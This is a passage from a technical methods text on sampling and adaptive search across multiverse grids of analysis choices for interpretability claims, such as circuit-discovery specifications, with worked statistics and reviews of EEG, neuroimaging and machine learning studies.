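The same formula shows how small a group of exceptions can be before a sample is likely to miss it. If contradictory specifications cover a share p of the grid, n picks miss all of them with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so finding at least one with 95% probability takes about

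n = 3 ÷ p

picks. A region that covers 10% of the grid takes about 30, and one that covers 1% takes about 300.

Small regions are common because exceptions often require a particular combination of choices. If a claim fails with only one of Mahale's 22 combinations of ablation operator and corrupted input, and only one of the four metrics, the exception covers 1/88 of the grid, and finding it takes about 260 picks.

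The rarest claim in Mahale's results, that the circuit is of moderate size and lies mainly in the early layers, came from 36 specifications. A sample would need about 600 usable claims to have a 95% chance of including it, which would take nearly 1,300 draws, counting those that yield no usable claim. A sample of 400 usable claims would have a 14% chance of missing it. Missing it would barely change the estimate of the modal share, because the 36 specifications are less than half a percent of the total.

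In the hurricane study, only twenty specifications gave a negative estimate. A random sample of 100 would have missed all twenty about 30% of the time. The analyst would then have correctly reported that negative estimates are rare or absent, but would not have learned which choices produce them. This matters if the twenty include the specification a critic prefers, because that would be the most useful result in the grid.

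### Spreading the sample over the axes

A random sample can leave out an option entirely. If an analyst picks 22 of Mahale's discovery cells at random, the sample will miss, on average, about eight of the 22 combinations of ablation operator and corrupted input, and will include others two or three times. Short and colleagues list this unequal representation among the difficulties of interpreting a sampled multiverse.

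*Stratified sampling* prevents it. The analyst divides the grid into groups, called strata, and takes a fixed number of specifications at random from each. This removes the luck in how many come from each group, so the estimate becomes more precise if the groups differ. Suppose two metrics each cover half of a grid, and 90% of the specifications with one metric and 20% with the other place a behaviour in the early layers. The overall share is 55%. For a simple random sample, the variance of the estimate is

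0.55 × 0.45 ÷ n = 0.248 ÷ n.

With equal numbers from each metric, only the variation within the two groups remains:

[½ × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 × 0.80] ÷ n = 0.125 ÷ n.

A stratified sample of 100 is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 200. If the two metrics had given the same share, stratifying would have made almost no difference.

Strata also let the analyst compensate for uneven losses. In Mahale's grid, collecting 100 claims for each of the four metrics would take about 1,130 picks, 450 of them for the sufficiency metric. The results would describe a grid in which each metric counts equally, not the grid of surviving specifications that Mahale reports. The analyst should decide beforehand which grid to describe, and weight the results if some strata are overrepresented relative to it.

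Stratifying on every axis at once soon becomes impossible, because the number of strata grows as fast as the grid. A *Latin hypercube* balances each axis separately instead. Suppose an analyst has enough compute for 12 runs in a grid of three ablation operators, four metrics and two thresholds. The analyst writes one column with each operator four times, a second with each metric three times and a third with each threshold six times. The analyst then shuffles each column separately and reads one specification from each row. Each option appears as often as the others on its axis. For a numerical axis, such as the regularisation strength of a probe, the analyst divides the range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each.

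Latin hypercube sampling works well when each choice shifts the result by a fixed amount regardless of the other choices, because those shifts cancel out across a balanced sample. It can do worse than simple random sampling when choices matter only in combination. For example, in a grid with two operators (zero and mean) and two corrupted inputs (A and B), the claim might hold only for zero with A and mean with B, so the true share is 50%. A Latin hypercube with two runs uses each operator and each input once, so it contains either both supporting pairs or neither, and the estimate is always 100% or 0%. Two different specifications picked at random would give the correct 50% two-thirds of the time. Larger designs reduce this risk but still don't balance combinations.

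A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points that cover a space evenly as more of them are used. On one axis running from 0 to 1, the first eight points are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4, 3/8, 7/8, 5/8 and 1/8, so each new point lands in a gap. The analyst assigns each option an equal stretch of its axis and runs the specification each point falls into. Every axis is evenly covered after 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, so the analyst can easily stop early or continue later. A Latin hypercube normally needs a fixed size from the start. Coverage is slightly uneven when an axis has three options, since 16 points divide into six, five and five. In a small grid, two points may fall on the same specification.

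Sobol sequences work best on numerical axes. Neighbouring thresholds probably give similar results, so testing two that are almost equal adds little. Ablation operators have no natural order, so spacing samples evenly along an arbitrary list of them only ensures that each operator appears about equally often.

The tests with 14, 29 and 59 picks assume independent picks, so they don't apply to evenly spread designs, whose points depend on one another. An unmodified Sobol sequence isn't random, so it supports no confidence statement. An analyst can randomise the sequence, repeat the whole design and calculate a margin of error from the differences between the estimates, for example using ten separately randomised sets of 40 instead of one set of 400. A simple random sample is easier to defend for certifying a claim.

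These designs also have to avoid invalid combinations. In Mahale's grid, treating the 22 valid pairs of ablation operator and corrupted input as a single axis avoids them.

### Sampling cells, then specifications within them

Specifications from the same discovery cell share computation, and simple random sampling doesn't take advantage of this. It therefore makes sense to pick cells at random first and then run several specifications in each. But specifications from the same cell tend to give similar results, so each extra one adds less information than one from a new cell.

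Let r be the correlation between two results from the same cell. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two results and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the analyst picks k cells and runs m specifications in each, recording 1 when a specification supports the named claim and 0 when it doesn't. A single result has variance v = p(1 − p). The sum of m results from one cell contains m of these variances and m(m − 1) covariances of r × v, so the average over all k cells has variance

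[v ÷ (k × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The last factor is the *design effect*, which is how many times more specifications the analyst needs than if each were picked independently. With 12 specifications per cell and r = 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so 60 specifications from five cells give only about as much information as nine independent ones.

The best number per cell depends on the compute for a new cell, C(cell), and for one more specification within it, C(spec). The total is k × [C(cell) + m × C(spec)]. Multiplying this by the variance shows how much compute a given precision takes. The product contains one term that falls as m grows, C(cell) × (1 − r) ÷ m, and one that rises, C(spec) × r × m. It is smallest where the two are equal:

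m = √{[C(cell) ÷ C(spec)] × [(1 − r) ÷ r]}.

For 100 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, scored by attribution patching with five steps, a new cell takes 1,600 forward-pass units and testing one more circuit takes 100. If r = 0.5, the best number of circuits to test per cell is √(16 × 1) = 4. The table shows what is needed to match the precision of 400 independent specifications.

| Specifications per cell | Design effect | Specifications needed | Cells needed | Total units |
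|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 400 | 680,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 600 | 300 | 540,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 250 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1,800 | 225 | 540,000 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 2,600 | 217 | 608,000 |

Using four per cell takes about a quarter less compute than using one per cell. Two or eight would be nearly as good, so a rough guess at r is enough. The best number would be eight for r = 0.2 and two for r = 0.8.

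A small pilot can supply the guess. The analyst runs every specification in perhaps 20 cells and records how often two from the same cell disagree about the named claim, and how often two from different cells do. Then

r = 1 − (disagreement within cells ÷ disagreement between cells).

If the two rates are 25% and 50%, r is 0.5. Mahale doesn't report this correlation, but it may be fairly low because all four metrics vary within each cell and the metric has a large effect on the claim.

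In Mahale's design, the twelve specifications in each cell share nearly all their compute, so an analyst should keep all twelve and sample only the cells. On average, a cell yields 5.7 usable claims. If r were 0.5, a sample of about 235 of the 1,320 cells would be enough to estimate the modal share to within 5 points, using about 18% of the compute needed for the full grid. The required sample would be somewhat larger in practice because some cells yield many more claims than others.

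Sampling complete cells is also better with exact patching, since scoring a cell takes at least 3.2 million units. With sparse dictionaries, each trained dictionary counts as a cell, so testing a hundred thresholds on two dictionaries still samples only two training runs.

To certify a claim, the analyst can run one random specification in each of 59 random cells, which makes the picks independent. If running the extra specifications takes little compute, the analyst can instead run every specification in those cells and count a cell as agreeing only if all its specifications support the claim. If all 59 cells agree, this supports the stronger conclusion that every specification supports the claim in at least 95% of cells.

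### A sampling test on a computed grid

The arithmetic for random samples is well established, but to learn which sampling method works best on a real multiverse, researchers have to run the full grid and compare the samples with it. In *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse?* (2025), Short, Hildebrandt and colleagues did this for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG signals need extensive cleaning before analysis, and laboratories clean them in many different ways.

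The recordings came from people who were classifying emotions. The researchers tried to predict how extraverted each person was from the Late Positive Potential, a slow brain response that tends to be stronger for emotional material. They ran 528 versions of the processing and analysis, then selected 26 of them (5%) by each of three methods: random sampling, stratified sampling and active learning, in which earlier results guide the next picks. They compared the distribution of model fit (how well the statistical models matched the data) in each sample with the distribution across all 528 versions.

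The samples differed in how well they represented the grid. Short, Hildebrandt and colleagues call this *multiverse sampling uncertainty*. Two teams could start from the same list of analyses and report different levels of robustness because they sampled it differently. The active learning sample came closest to the median fit of all 528 analyses.

This is weak evidence that active learning is generally better. In 95% of random samples of 26 specifications from the 528, the sample median falls between about the 31st and 69th percentiles of the full grid, so a single random sample could do badly or very well by luck. A fair comparison would repeat each method many times and compare the typical error. The median is also easier to estimate than rare exceptions are to find. To have a 95% chance of finding a contradictory region with 26 random picks, the region would have to cover about 11% of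 the grid.

The study examined a numerical measure of fit in one EEG data set, whereas a claim about a circuit is usually categorical and can change abruptly when one setting changes. Anyone with the stored results of a full grid, such as Mahale's, could repeat the same comparison for circuits thousands of times without rerunning the model.

### What a share of specifications means

Any sampling method gives a share of specifications, not the probability that the claim is true. One reason the two differ is that some specifications may be more likely to be correct than others. Hall and colleagues, who surveyed how researchers display multiverses, call confusion between the two the "illusion of probability", according to Rohrer and colleagues.

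The share also depends on how the analyst lists the specifications. Suppose a head matters under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. If the grid has one level for each, the claim that the head matters holds in 50% of specifications. If another analyst counts three reference sets for the mean as separate levels, the share rises to 75%, even though the model and the head are the same. A random sample of 400 specifications would estimate either share to within 5 points. Running the full grid would remove the sampling error but not the difference between the two shares.

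Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result that occurs in the multiverse as possible, even if only one specification produces it. Rohrer and colleagues object that this makes sense only if every specification is justified, and that even then researchers rarely find it attractive, because they are expected to provide evidence for a conclusion. The recommendation also leaves little use for random sampling, because a sample can show that a contrary result is possible but can almost never rule one out. If only one specification in a grid of 8,000 gives a contrary result, the analyst has to run 7,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

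The share of analyses that reach a claim can be useful even if it isn't the probability that the claim is true, provided that the grid of analyses is public. Mahale proposes that anyone filing a claim should list the axes and levels, cite a source for each level, publish the code that turns circuits into claims, and report the modal share and the flip rate. A regulator could use these figures without deciding which analysis is correct. For such a grid, the share is the chance that someone who picked an analysis at random from the published list would reach the same claim.

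Many analysts keep their software's default settings, so they don't choose every option equally often. To estimate how often working analysts would agree, one could sample options in proportion to their use in published studies. This would predict agreement better than sampling all options equally, but it would give the most weight to the most popular options, whether or not they are the best.

Reporting a separate share for each level reduces the dependence on the list. In the ablation example, the claim holds in 100% of specifications under each version of the mean and in 0% under zero ablation, whether the list counts the mean once or three times. However a reader weights the operators, the overall share lies between the lowest and highest of the separate shares. Reporting separate shares does require a larger sample. To estimate the share to within 5 points for each of four operators,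 an analyst needs about 400 usable specifications per operator, or 1,600 in all.

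## Adaptive sampling guided by earlier results

In adaptive sampling, analysts use early results to choose later runs, usually with a surrogate model that predicts the results of untested specifications. If the first 50 runs show that a claim always holds with one metric and often fails with another, an analyst sampling at random would still divide the next 50 equally between the two metrics. In the EEG comparison, the adaptive sample came closest to the full grid, though in a single trial.

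### Mapping, worst cases and optimisation

Which specification to run next depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *mapping*, the analyst wants to predict the result of every specification, so the most useful run is the one that most reduces uncertainty across the whole grid. In a *worst-case search*, the analyst wants to find the specification in which the claim does worst, so the most useful run is the one where the claim looks most likely to fail. In *optimisation*, the analyst wants to find the analysis that performs best, such as the settings that give the most faithful circuit.

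Mapping and worst-case search test whether a claim is robust, but optimisation does not, because it yields one good analysis and little information about the others. If the analyst optimises support for the claim itself, the search efficiently finds analyses that confirm it.

Sampling only to find the best settings can miss many other good ones, as a small experiment in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) shows. Bell, Kampman and colleagues trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant breast tumours and varied two of its settings. From the same starting sample, they ran 23 further combinations chosen to find the best accuracy and 23 chosen to map how accuracy varied across the settings. The optimisation runs suggested a single region of good settings. The mapping runs showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where almost any value of one setting worked if the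 other changed with it. Both sets of runs reached about the same best accuracy.

A worst-case search can refute a claim with one valid counterexample, but it gives little information about how common exceptions are. Failing to find a counterexample is also weak evidence for the claim. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit, random sets of heads revealed no large discrepancy, but a greedy search did. A better search might have found an even larger one.

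### Choosing runs with a surrogate model

Bell and colleagues developed their method for machine learning, where choices such as the learning rate are continuous and nobody can run every value. It has four steps:

1. Run an initial set of specifications, spread over the grid with a Sobol sequence.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results.
3. Use the surrogate to choose another batch, and run it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

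The surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts each untested specification from the tested ones that resemble it and attaches a variance to every prediction. Let y be the list of results so far, measured as departures from the expected average. Let k be the list of similarities between a new specification x and each tested one, K the table of similarities among the tested ones, and S the noise in the results. Then

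prediction at x = kᵀ(K + S)⁻¹y

variance at x = k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + S)⁻¹k,

where k(x,x) is the variance at x before any runs. With a single noise-free run and a starting variance of 1, these reduce to r × y and 1 − r², where r is the similarity between the two specifications. If the tested specification gave 0.6, the prediction for one with a similarity of 0.8 is 0.48, with a variance of 0.36. For one with a similarity of 0.2, the prediction is 0.12 and the variance is 0.96, so the run has told the analyst almost nothing about it.

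Bell and colleagues calculate similarity from distance with a standard formula, the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

similarity = (1 + √5 d + 5d²/3) × exp(−√5 d).

Here d is the distance between two specifications divided by a *length scale*, which the software estimates separately for each axis. The similarity is 0.83 at half a length scale, 0.52 at one and 0.14 at two. An axis that hardly affects the result gets a long length scale, so a run at one point on that axis helps predict the results at distant points.

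To choose the next run, the analyst calculates how much each candidate would reduce the total variance:

gain from x = sum over all specifications p of [variance at p now − variance at p after running x].

Suppose there are three thresholds, low, middle and high. The middle one has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, and the low and high ones have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. Running the low one first would leave variances of 0, 0.36 and 0.75, a total of 1.11. Running the middle one first would leave 0.36, 0 and 0.36, a total of 0.72, so the analyst starts with the middle one.

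The results y appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the one for the variance. Earlier results therefore influence a mapping search only indirectly, by changing the estimated length scales and noise. If those estimates stayed fixed, the analyst could choose every run in advance. Worst-case search and optimisation use the predictions, so they depend much more on the first runs' results.

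The stopping rule compares two surrogates. In the additive one, each axis shifts the result by an amount that doesn't depend on the other axes. The other allows interactions. The *Bayes factor* is

K = probability of the results under the additive model ÷ probability under the interaction model.

Bell and colleagues propose sampling until the factor K (unrelated to the table of similarities) is conclusive in either direction. That settles whether the axes interact, but not whether the claim holds. For a robustness check, it would make more sense to stop when the uncertainty range for the share of specifications supporting the claim no longer includes the relevant threshold, such as 80%.

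### Two disputes in machine learning

Bell and colleagues first examined a dispute about Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. Wilson and colleagues had claimed that an older method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, gives more accurate models. Two later teams found settings under which SGD's advantage disappeared. This refutes the claim as a universal rule but doesn't show which result is typical.

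Bell and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on an image classifier at 96 combinations of the learning rate and epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people leave at its default. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates, starting at 0.001. Adam did better below that range and, less certainly, above it. The paper gives the upper end of SGD's range as 10^½, which is outside the tested range and is probably a misprint for 10^−½, or about 0.3.

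The learning rate explained about 99% of the variance in the surrogate's predictions, while epsilon explained almost none. A Bayes factor of 2,635 gave strong evidence that the two don't interact. But epsilon never exceeded 0.0001 in these runs, and Adam behaves more like SGD with momentum when epsilon is large. The values that mattered in the earlier replications may therefore lie outside the search space, where no sampling rule could have found them.

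The comparison also gave both methods the same learning rate in each run. In practice, people would tune each method separately, so many of these specifications are poor tests of which method is better. SGD's share of wins also depends on the range of learning rates tested. On the corrected reading, SGD won across 2.5 of the four orders of magnitude tested, or 63%. If the range had started at 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, and Adam had still been ahead at the low end, SGD's share would have been 50%.

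The other dispute was whether training on larger batches of examples makes a network worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate, network design and data set. They report 224 runs, or seven groups of 32, although their description of the design gives six groups. Nine runs failed to converge and another 115 didn't reach the required 99% accuracy on the training data. Of the remaining 100, 22 used the Tiny ImageNet data set, on which no network got more than 1% of the test images right. The conclusions therefore rest mainly on the other 78 runs.

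On the other two data sets, accuracy held up with larger batches as long as the learning rate rose as well. This means that batch size and learning rate interact, but the Bayes factor of 0.58 is only weak evidence for an interaction. If the prior probability of an interaction was 50%, a factor of 0.58 raises it to 1 ÷ 1.58, or 63%. Without Tiny ImageNet, the factor was 0.34 and the probability 75%. By a common convention, factors between a third and three are barely worth mentioning. Sampling therefore ended well before it would have under a rule of waiting for a conclusive factor.

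The sensitivity estimates are also uncertain. Batch size explained 2% of the variance alone and 15% with its interactions, while the learning rate explained 3% alone and 19% with its interactions. Both estimates that include interactions have a standard deviation of 11 points. The data set alone explained 83%, probably because of the failures on Tiny ImageNet.

The plotted results are more persuasive because the same plateau appears for all three network designs. However, the surrogate shares information between designs, so its maps would look somewhat alike even if the designs differed. The whole project took 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775.

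### Arranging pipelines by similarity

Methods of cleaning a brain scan have no natural order, unlike numerical settings such as learning rates. Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, solved this problem by placing pipelines with similar results close together on a map. They then used active learning on the map, with a Gaussian process as the surrogate.

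In their main example, the researchers predicted the age of 14- to 26-year-olds from connections between brain regions. Combining two ways to correct for head movement, 17 thresholds for counting a connection and 16 measures of network structure gave 544 pipelines. To build the map, the researchers ran all 544 on data from 50 people. For each pipeline, they calculated how similar every pair of people looked, which gave 1,225 numbers. Pipelines with similar lists of numbers were close together on the map.

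The search used another 198 people. After ten random picks, the researchers chose each new point by the highest value of

predicted performance + κ × standard deviation of the prediction.

With κ = 10, uncertainty dominates and the search spreads over the map, while with κ = 0.1 the search soon settles near the best result so far. Even with κ = 10, the search favours pipelines that predict age well, so it compromises between mapping and optimisation.

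After 50 iterations with κ = 10, the predicted and actual performance of the 544 pipelines had a rank correlation of 0.40. In a second example, where 384 pipelines were used to distinguish autistic people from controls, the correlation was 0.55. Squaring these figures suggests that the surrogate captured about 16% and 30% of the variation in rank. That is enough to identify broad regions of better and worse pipelines, but not to predict individual ones reliably. In the age example, there was also little variation to predict, because the average error ranged only from 2.22 to 2.62 years.

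The search was less dependable for finding the best pipeline. The researchers repeated it 20 times from different random starts and tested each chosen pipeline on data from people left out of the search. In the autism example, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where guessing would score 0.5, and two of the 20 pipelines scored below 0.5.

Building the map reduces the saving in compute. In the age example, all 544 pipelines were run on 50 people to build the map, and the search then ran 50 pipelines on 198 people. If processing each person takes the same compute, that is 544 × 50 + 50 × 198 = 37,100 units, against 107,712 for running every pipeline on the 198 people. The search tested only 9% of the pipelines but took about a third of the compute once the map is included. In the autism example, it took nearly half. Dafflon and colleagues suggest building the map once on a large public data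 set and reusing it for a new one, which would work if pipelines resemble each other in similar ways in both.

They also see a statistical advantage in running fewer analyses on the same people, since each extra analysis is another chance to find a pattern by luck. An analyst could use new participants for each step. Their main comparison, however, is between high and low values of κ. Fitting the same surrogate to 50 random pipelines might have worked as well.

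In *An Extended Active Learning Approach to Multiverse Analysis* (2023), Kristanto, Giesing and colleagues applied the method to general cognition, which researchers infer from several tests because they cannot measure it directly. They used brain scans from 1,491 people in one study and 833 in another. In both, they report that similar pipelines clustered on the map and that active learning successfully estimated the performance of every pipeline. This supports the method's use beyond the original data, but both studies involve brain networks and predict a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no claim.

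### A case where random search did better

In *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (2019), Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener found that random search gave more accurate results than an adaptive method when they studied how much each step of an image-classification pipeline contributes to its errors. The pipeline extracted features from an image, transformed them and classified the result, with two algorithms available for each step. The algorithms and their settings gave 2,550 combinations.

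The contribution of a step is

(average, over the step's algorithms, of the lowest error achieved with each) − (lowest error overall).

Chowdhury and colleagues compared estimates from random search and from a Bayesian optimiser called SMAC with those from the full grid, using four sets of medical and materials-science images. Random search matched the full grid more closely than SMAC did and took about as much computing time. They attribute this to SMAC sampling fewer configurations.

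The optimiser's goal probably mattered as well. Suppose the lowest errors with two algorithms are 0.20 and 0.30. The step's contribution is the mean of the two minus the lower one, or 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. An optimiser soon abandons the worse algorithm, and if the lowest error it has seen there is 0.40, the estimate doubles to 0.10. The study is therefore good evidence against reusing an optimiser's runs to estimate how results vary across all the analysis choices. It doesn't test a rule like the one Bell and colleagues used, which chooses runs to reduce uncertainty everywhere.

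### Biased shares and waiting time

Adaptive selection can badly distort estimates of the share of specifications that support a claim. Suppose the claim fails in 100 of 1,000 specifications, and a worst-case search puts 40 of its 60 runs among those 100. Only 20 of the 60 results (33%) support the claim, although the true share is 90%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the final analysis of an adaptive experiment must account for selection probabilities that change over time.

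One way to do this is to weight each run by one divided by its probability of selection. If the 40 runs were a random 40 of the 100 failures, each had a probability of 0.4 and gets a weight of 2.5. The other 20, from 900 specifications, had a probability of 1/45 and get a weight of 45. The estimated share is then

(20 × 45) ÷ (20 × 45 + 40 × 2.5) = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%.

This works only if every specification had some chance of selection and the analyst recorded that chance. A rule that always runs the highest-scoring candidate gives the others no chance at that step. The analyst can instead estimate the share by averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole grid, but then any error in the surrogate affects the estimate.

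A random audit can correct that error. After fitting the surrogate, the analyst runs specifications picked at random from the whole grid, averages the actual results minus the predictions, and adds that average to the predicted share. If the surrogate predicts 90% support and the audit results average six points below their predictions, the corrected share is 84%. When the surrogate is right about nine specifications in ten, an audit of 154 gives a margin of error of at most about 5 points. Without a surrogate, the same margin can take 385 random runs. The analyst must not fit the surrogate to the audit results until after this calculation.

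Adaptive sampling also takes longer, because the analyst has to wait for earlier results before choosing the next specifications. With 50 machines and one hour per run, 200 random specifications take four hours. Choosing and running them one at a time takes 200 hours. Ten batches of 20 take ten hours and leave 30 machines idle. Larger batches shorten the total time but give the analyst fewer chances to adjust the sampling.

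### Unordered options and sudden changes

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel assumes that similar specifications give similar results, but a claim about a circuit can change abruptly. If the circuit's dominant layers change from late to early at some threshold, two runs on the same side of the threshold will agree, and the Gaussian process may predict the wrong claim with high confidence just past it. Predicting the underlying number, such as the percentage of connections in the late layers, works better than predicting the label, because a shrinking margin can show that a change is near. This doesn't help if the number itself jumps.

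Bell and colleagues handled unordered options by using the surrogate to estimate how strongly the results for different options correlate. Their model has two parameters per option, so an axis with many options needs many runs before the estimates are useful. The 22 combinations of ablation operator and corrupted input in Mahale's grid would need 44 parameters.

A regression tree doesn't require the options to be in any order. It splits the specifications by one choice at a time, for example by metric and then by ablation operator, and predicts the average result in each final group. *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) uses such a tree to identify which modelling decisions change predictions about whether people will reoffend. A single tree can represent a sudden change in results but doesn't indicate where its predictions are uncertain. SMAC uses a random forest, a set of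 many trees fitted to different samples of the results. Where the trees' predictions differ widely, the analyst has reason to run another specification.

### Screening with a cheap approximation

An analyst can approximate every specification with little compute and then run only some of them exactly, instead of predicting the results of untested specifications from a few exact runs. Interpretability researchers already do this with model components. Kramár and colleagues rank components by attribution patching and then check the highest-ranked ones with exact patching. Patching every neuron activation separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes, one per activation, for a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

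The approximation can still rank an important component too low to get an exact check. Kramár and colleagues traced such misses to two causes:

- **Saturated attention.** A head may already give nearly all its attention to one word. A small change then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, although replacing the activation completely would move the attention elsewhere. Recalculating the attention exactly and approximating only the later steps fixes this, for less than the cost of two extra forward passes.
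- **Cancellation.** A component may raise the right answer's score directly by 5 and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.5. If the approximation puts the indirect effect at 4.95, a 10% error, the net effect appears to be 0.05. Repeating the backward pass with a different layer's gradient blocked each time reduces such misses, at the cost of one backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues estimate what the screen still missed by patching random sets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the sets that include it with that of the sets that don't. This gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect if the effects of different components roughly add up.

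The same three stages would work for specifications. Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 discovery cells with attribution patching, and the claim holds in 900 and fails in 100. The analyst reruns the 100 exactly and confirms 60 failures, then exactly reruns a random 59 of the 900. If the claim holds in all 59, the analyst can be 95% confident that the screen missed failures in fewer than 45 of the 900 cells (5%). This takes 159 exact runs instead of 1,000. For GPT-2 small, with 100 prompt pairs and five steps, screening all 1,000 cells takes at most half the compute of scoring one cell exactly.

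If the claim fails in 12 of the 59 instead, the 900 probably contain about 180 hidden failures, three times as many as the screen found. The approximation then poorly predicts where the claim fails, and the analyst would do better to sample exact runs at random. This is a realistic risk. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses in code, found that circuits from edge attribution patching were not reasonably faithful, so the researchers switched to exact patching.

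The approximation can also be more accurate for some options than for others. If it is accurate for mean ablation but inaccurate for zero ablation, the screen may show a disagreement between the operators that exact patching would not. Auditing each operator separately would reveal the difference in accuracy.

### Adapting these methods to patching

No published study seems to have chosen specifications adaptively for patching or sparse dictionaries. Adaptive sampling is rarely necessary for probes, because training a full grid of them takes so little compute.

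Interpretability researchers use adaptive searches for other purposes. Kramár and colleagues tested a method that measures components on a few prompts and then runs a full test on the most promising ones. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that find formulas to fit data, searches for circuits by evolving a population of 40 candidates over 250 generations. For two operations, the study used only mean patching, partly to save compute and partly because the search had already found correct circuits. Stopping after a success is an informal kind of adaptive selection, and readers can't tell whether the other patching method would have given a different answer.

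In a neighbouring field, *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) uses a method that gives more trials to promising candidates when choosing which parts of a model to remove. Of 28 highlighted comparisons with a simpler greedy search on language models, 11 were statistically significant, and six remained so after correction for multiple tests. Here, too, the aim is to find a good option rather than to test a claim.

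For example, an analyst might apply these methods to patching to check the claim that a circuit lies mainly in the late layers. The analyst searches for the circuit with ACDC, so each new threshold may require another search. Three replacement values (zero, the activation from a sentence with the names swapped, and the activation from a sentence with new names), two metrics and five thresholds make 30 specifications.

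The surrogate predicts a margin, the percentage of the circuit's connections in the late layers minus 50. Before the first run, the analyst expects a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The analyst also assumes these similarities:

- 0.7 between the two kinds of sentence, and 0.3 between zero and either of them
- 0.5 between the two metrics
- 0.8 for each step between thresholds, so 0.64 for two steps.

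Multiplying the three values gives the similarity between two specifications. The first run uses swapped names, the logit difference and the middle threshold, and finds 74% of the connections in the late layers, a margin of 24. If we ignore noise, the Gaussian process then gives these predictions for three of the other specifications.

| Possible next run | Similarity to first run | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance that the claim holds | Reduction in remaining variance |
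|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, but one threshold step away | 0.80 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 95% | 5% |
| New names, other metric, one threshold step away | 0.28 | 6.7 | 19.2 | 64% | 17% |
| Zero, other metric, two threshold steps away | 0.10 | 2.3 | 19.9 | 55% | 14% |

For mapping, the analyst would choose the run with new names, which reduces the total variance more than any other specification in the grid. For a worst-case search, the analyst could choose the specification with the lowest margin minus two standard deviations, which is zero ablation. Optimising the margin with κ = 0.1 would select the specification most like the first, where another confirmation is likely and would add little.

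The similarities in this example are guesses, and if they are poor, the analyst would choose the wrong runs. The analyst could instead measure them with Dafflon and colleagues' approach, by running every specification on a few prompts and comparing the connection scores. The surrogate also has to allow for interactions between axes. In Mahale's grid, the interaction between the ablation operator and the corrupted input accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). A surrogate that only added up a separate effect for each axis would miss most of that variation.

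Prompt seeds need different treatment because nothing specific to seed 3 helps predict seed 4. The analyst can treat differences between seeds as noise and choose whether to repeat a specification with a new seed or try a different specification. Specifications that yield no circuit need a second surrogate, which predicts whether there will be a result. More than half of Mahale's specifications yielded no claim, and Bell and colleagues excluded a similar share of their runs on batch size. Without the second surrogate, an adaptive search could use many runs in a region that is uncertain only because nothing there produces a circuit.

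Where several specifications share a search, the analyst should choose discovery cells instead of single specifications, dividing each cell's total gain by the compute it needs. Adaptive selection is unnecessary for attribution patching on a small model, because running Mahale's entire grid, including the tests of the circuits, would take roughly as much compute as scoring a single cell exactly. It could save much more compute with exact patching or large dictionaries. But an analyst with enough compute for only ten dictionaries, of different widths, sparsity levels and designs, would have too few results to fit a reliable surrogate and would learn more by spreading the ten evenly across those options.

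## Reporting only the choices that matter most

An analyst who can't run or sample the full grid can shrink it by varying only the axes that matter most to the claim and fixing each of the others at one level. If only the metric and the ablation operator mattered in Mahale's grid, 4 × 7 = 28 specifications would be as informative as the planned 18,480. But the analyst first has to find out which axes matter, and there are several ways to define "matter".

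### Three rankings that can disagree

The simplest method is to start from one baseline specification and change one choice at a time. A choice matters if changing it changes the claim.

Another method is to calculate how much of the variance in the results an axis explains, either alone or with its interactions:

alone = variance of the average results at each level ÷ total variance

with interactions = average variance left after fixing all other axes ÷ total variance.

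The gap between these shares, which was wide for batch size in Bell and colleagues' experiments, comes from choices that matter only in combination.

Mahale instead measured how far the flip rate falls when every analyst has to use the same level of an axis. This is probably the most useful measure for a regulator, who could require everyone to use a particular metric.

The three methods can disagree even in a tiny grid. Suppose an analyst has two ablation operators and two corrupted inputs, and runs each of the four combinations on many samples of prompts. The claim is the same for every sample. The baseline combination gives "late layers". In grid A, the claim becomes "early layers" only if both the operator and the input change. In grid B, it becomes "early layers" if either one changes alone, but stays "late layers" if both change. In each grid, the operator and the input score equally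 on every measure.

| Measure, for either axis | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| One change from the baseline | Same claim | Different claim |
| Variance explained alone | 33% | 0% |
| Variance explained with interactions | 67% | 100% |
| Flip rate before fixing the axis | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Flip rate after fixing the axis | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In grid A, someone who changes one choice at a time gets "late layers" all three times and concludes that neither choice matters, although a quarter of the specifications give "early layers". If they had started from the combination that gives "early layers", both choices would have seemed decisive. In grid B, changing one choice at a time correctly shows that both choices matter, but requiring everyone to use the same operator would not reduce disagreement.

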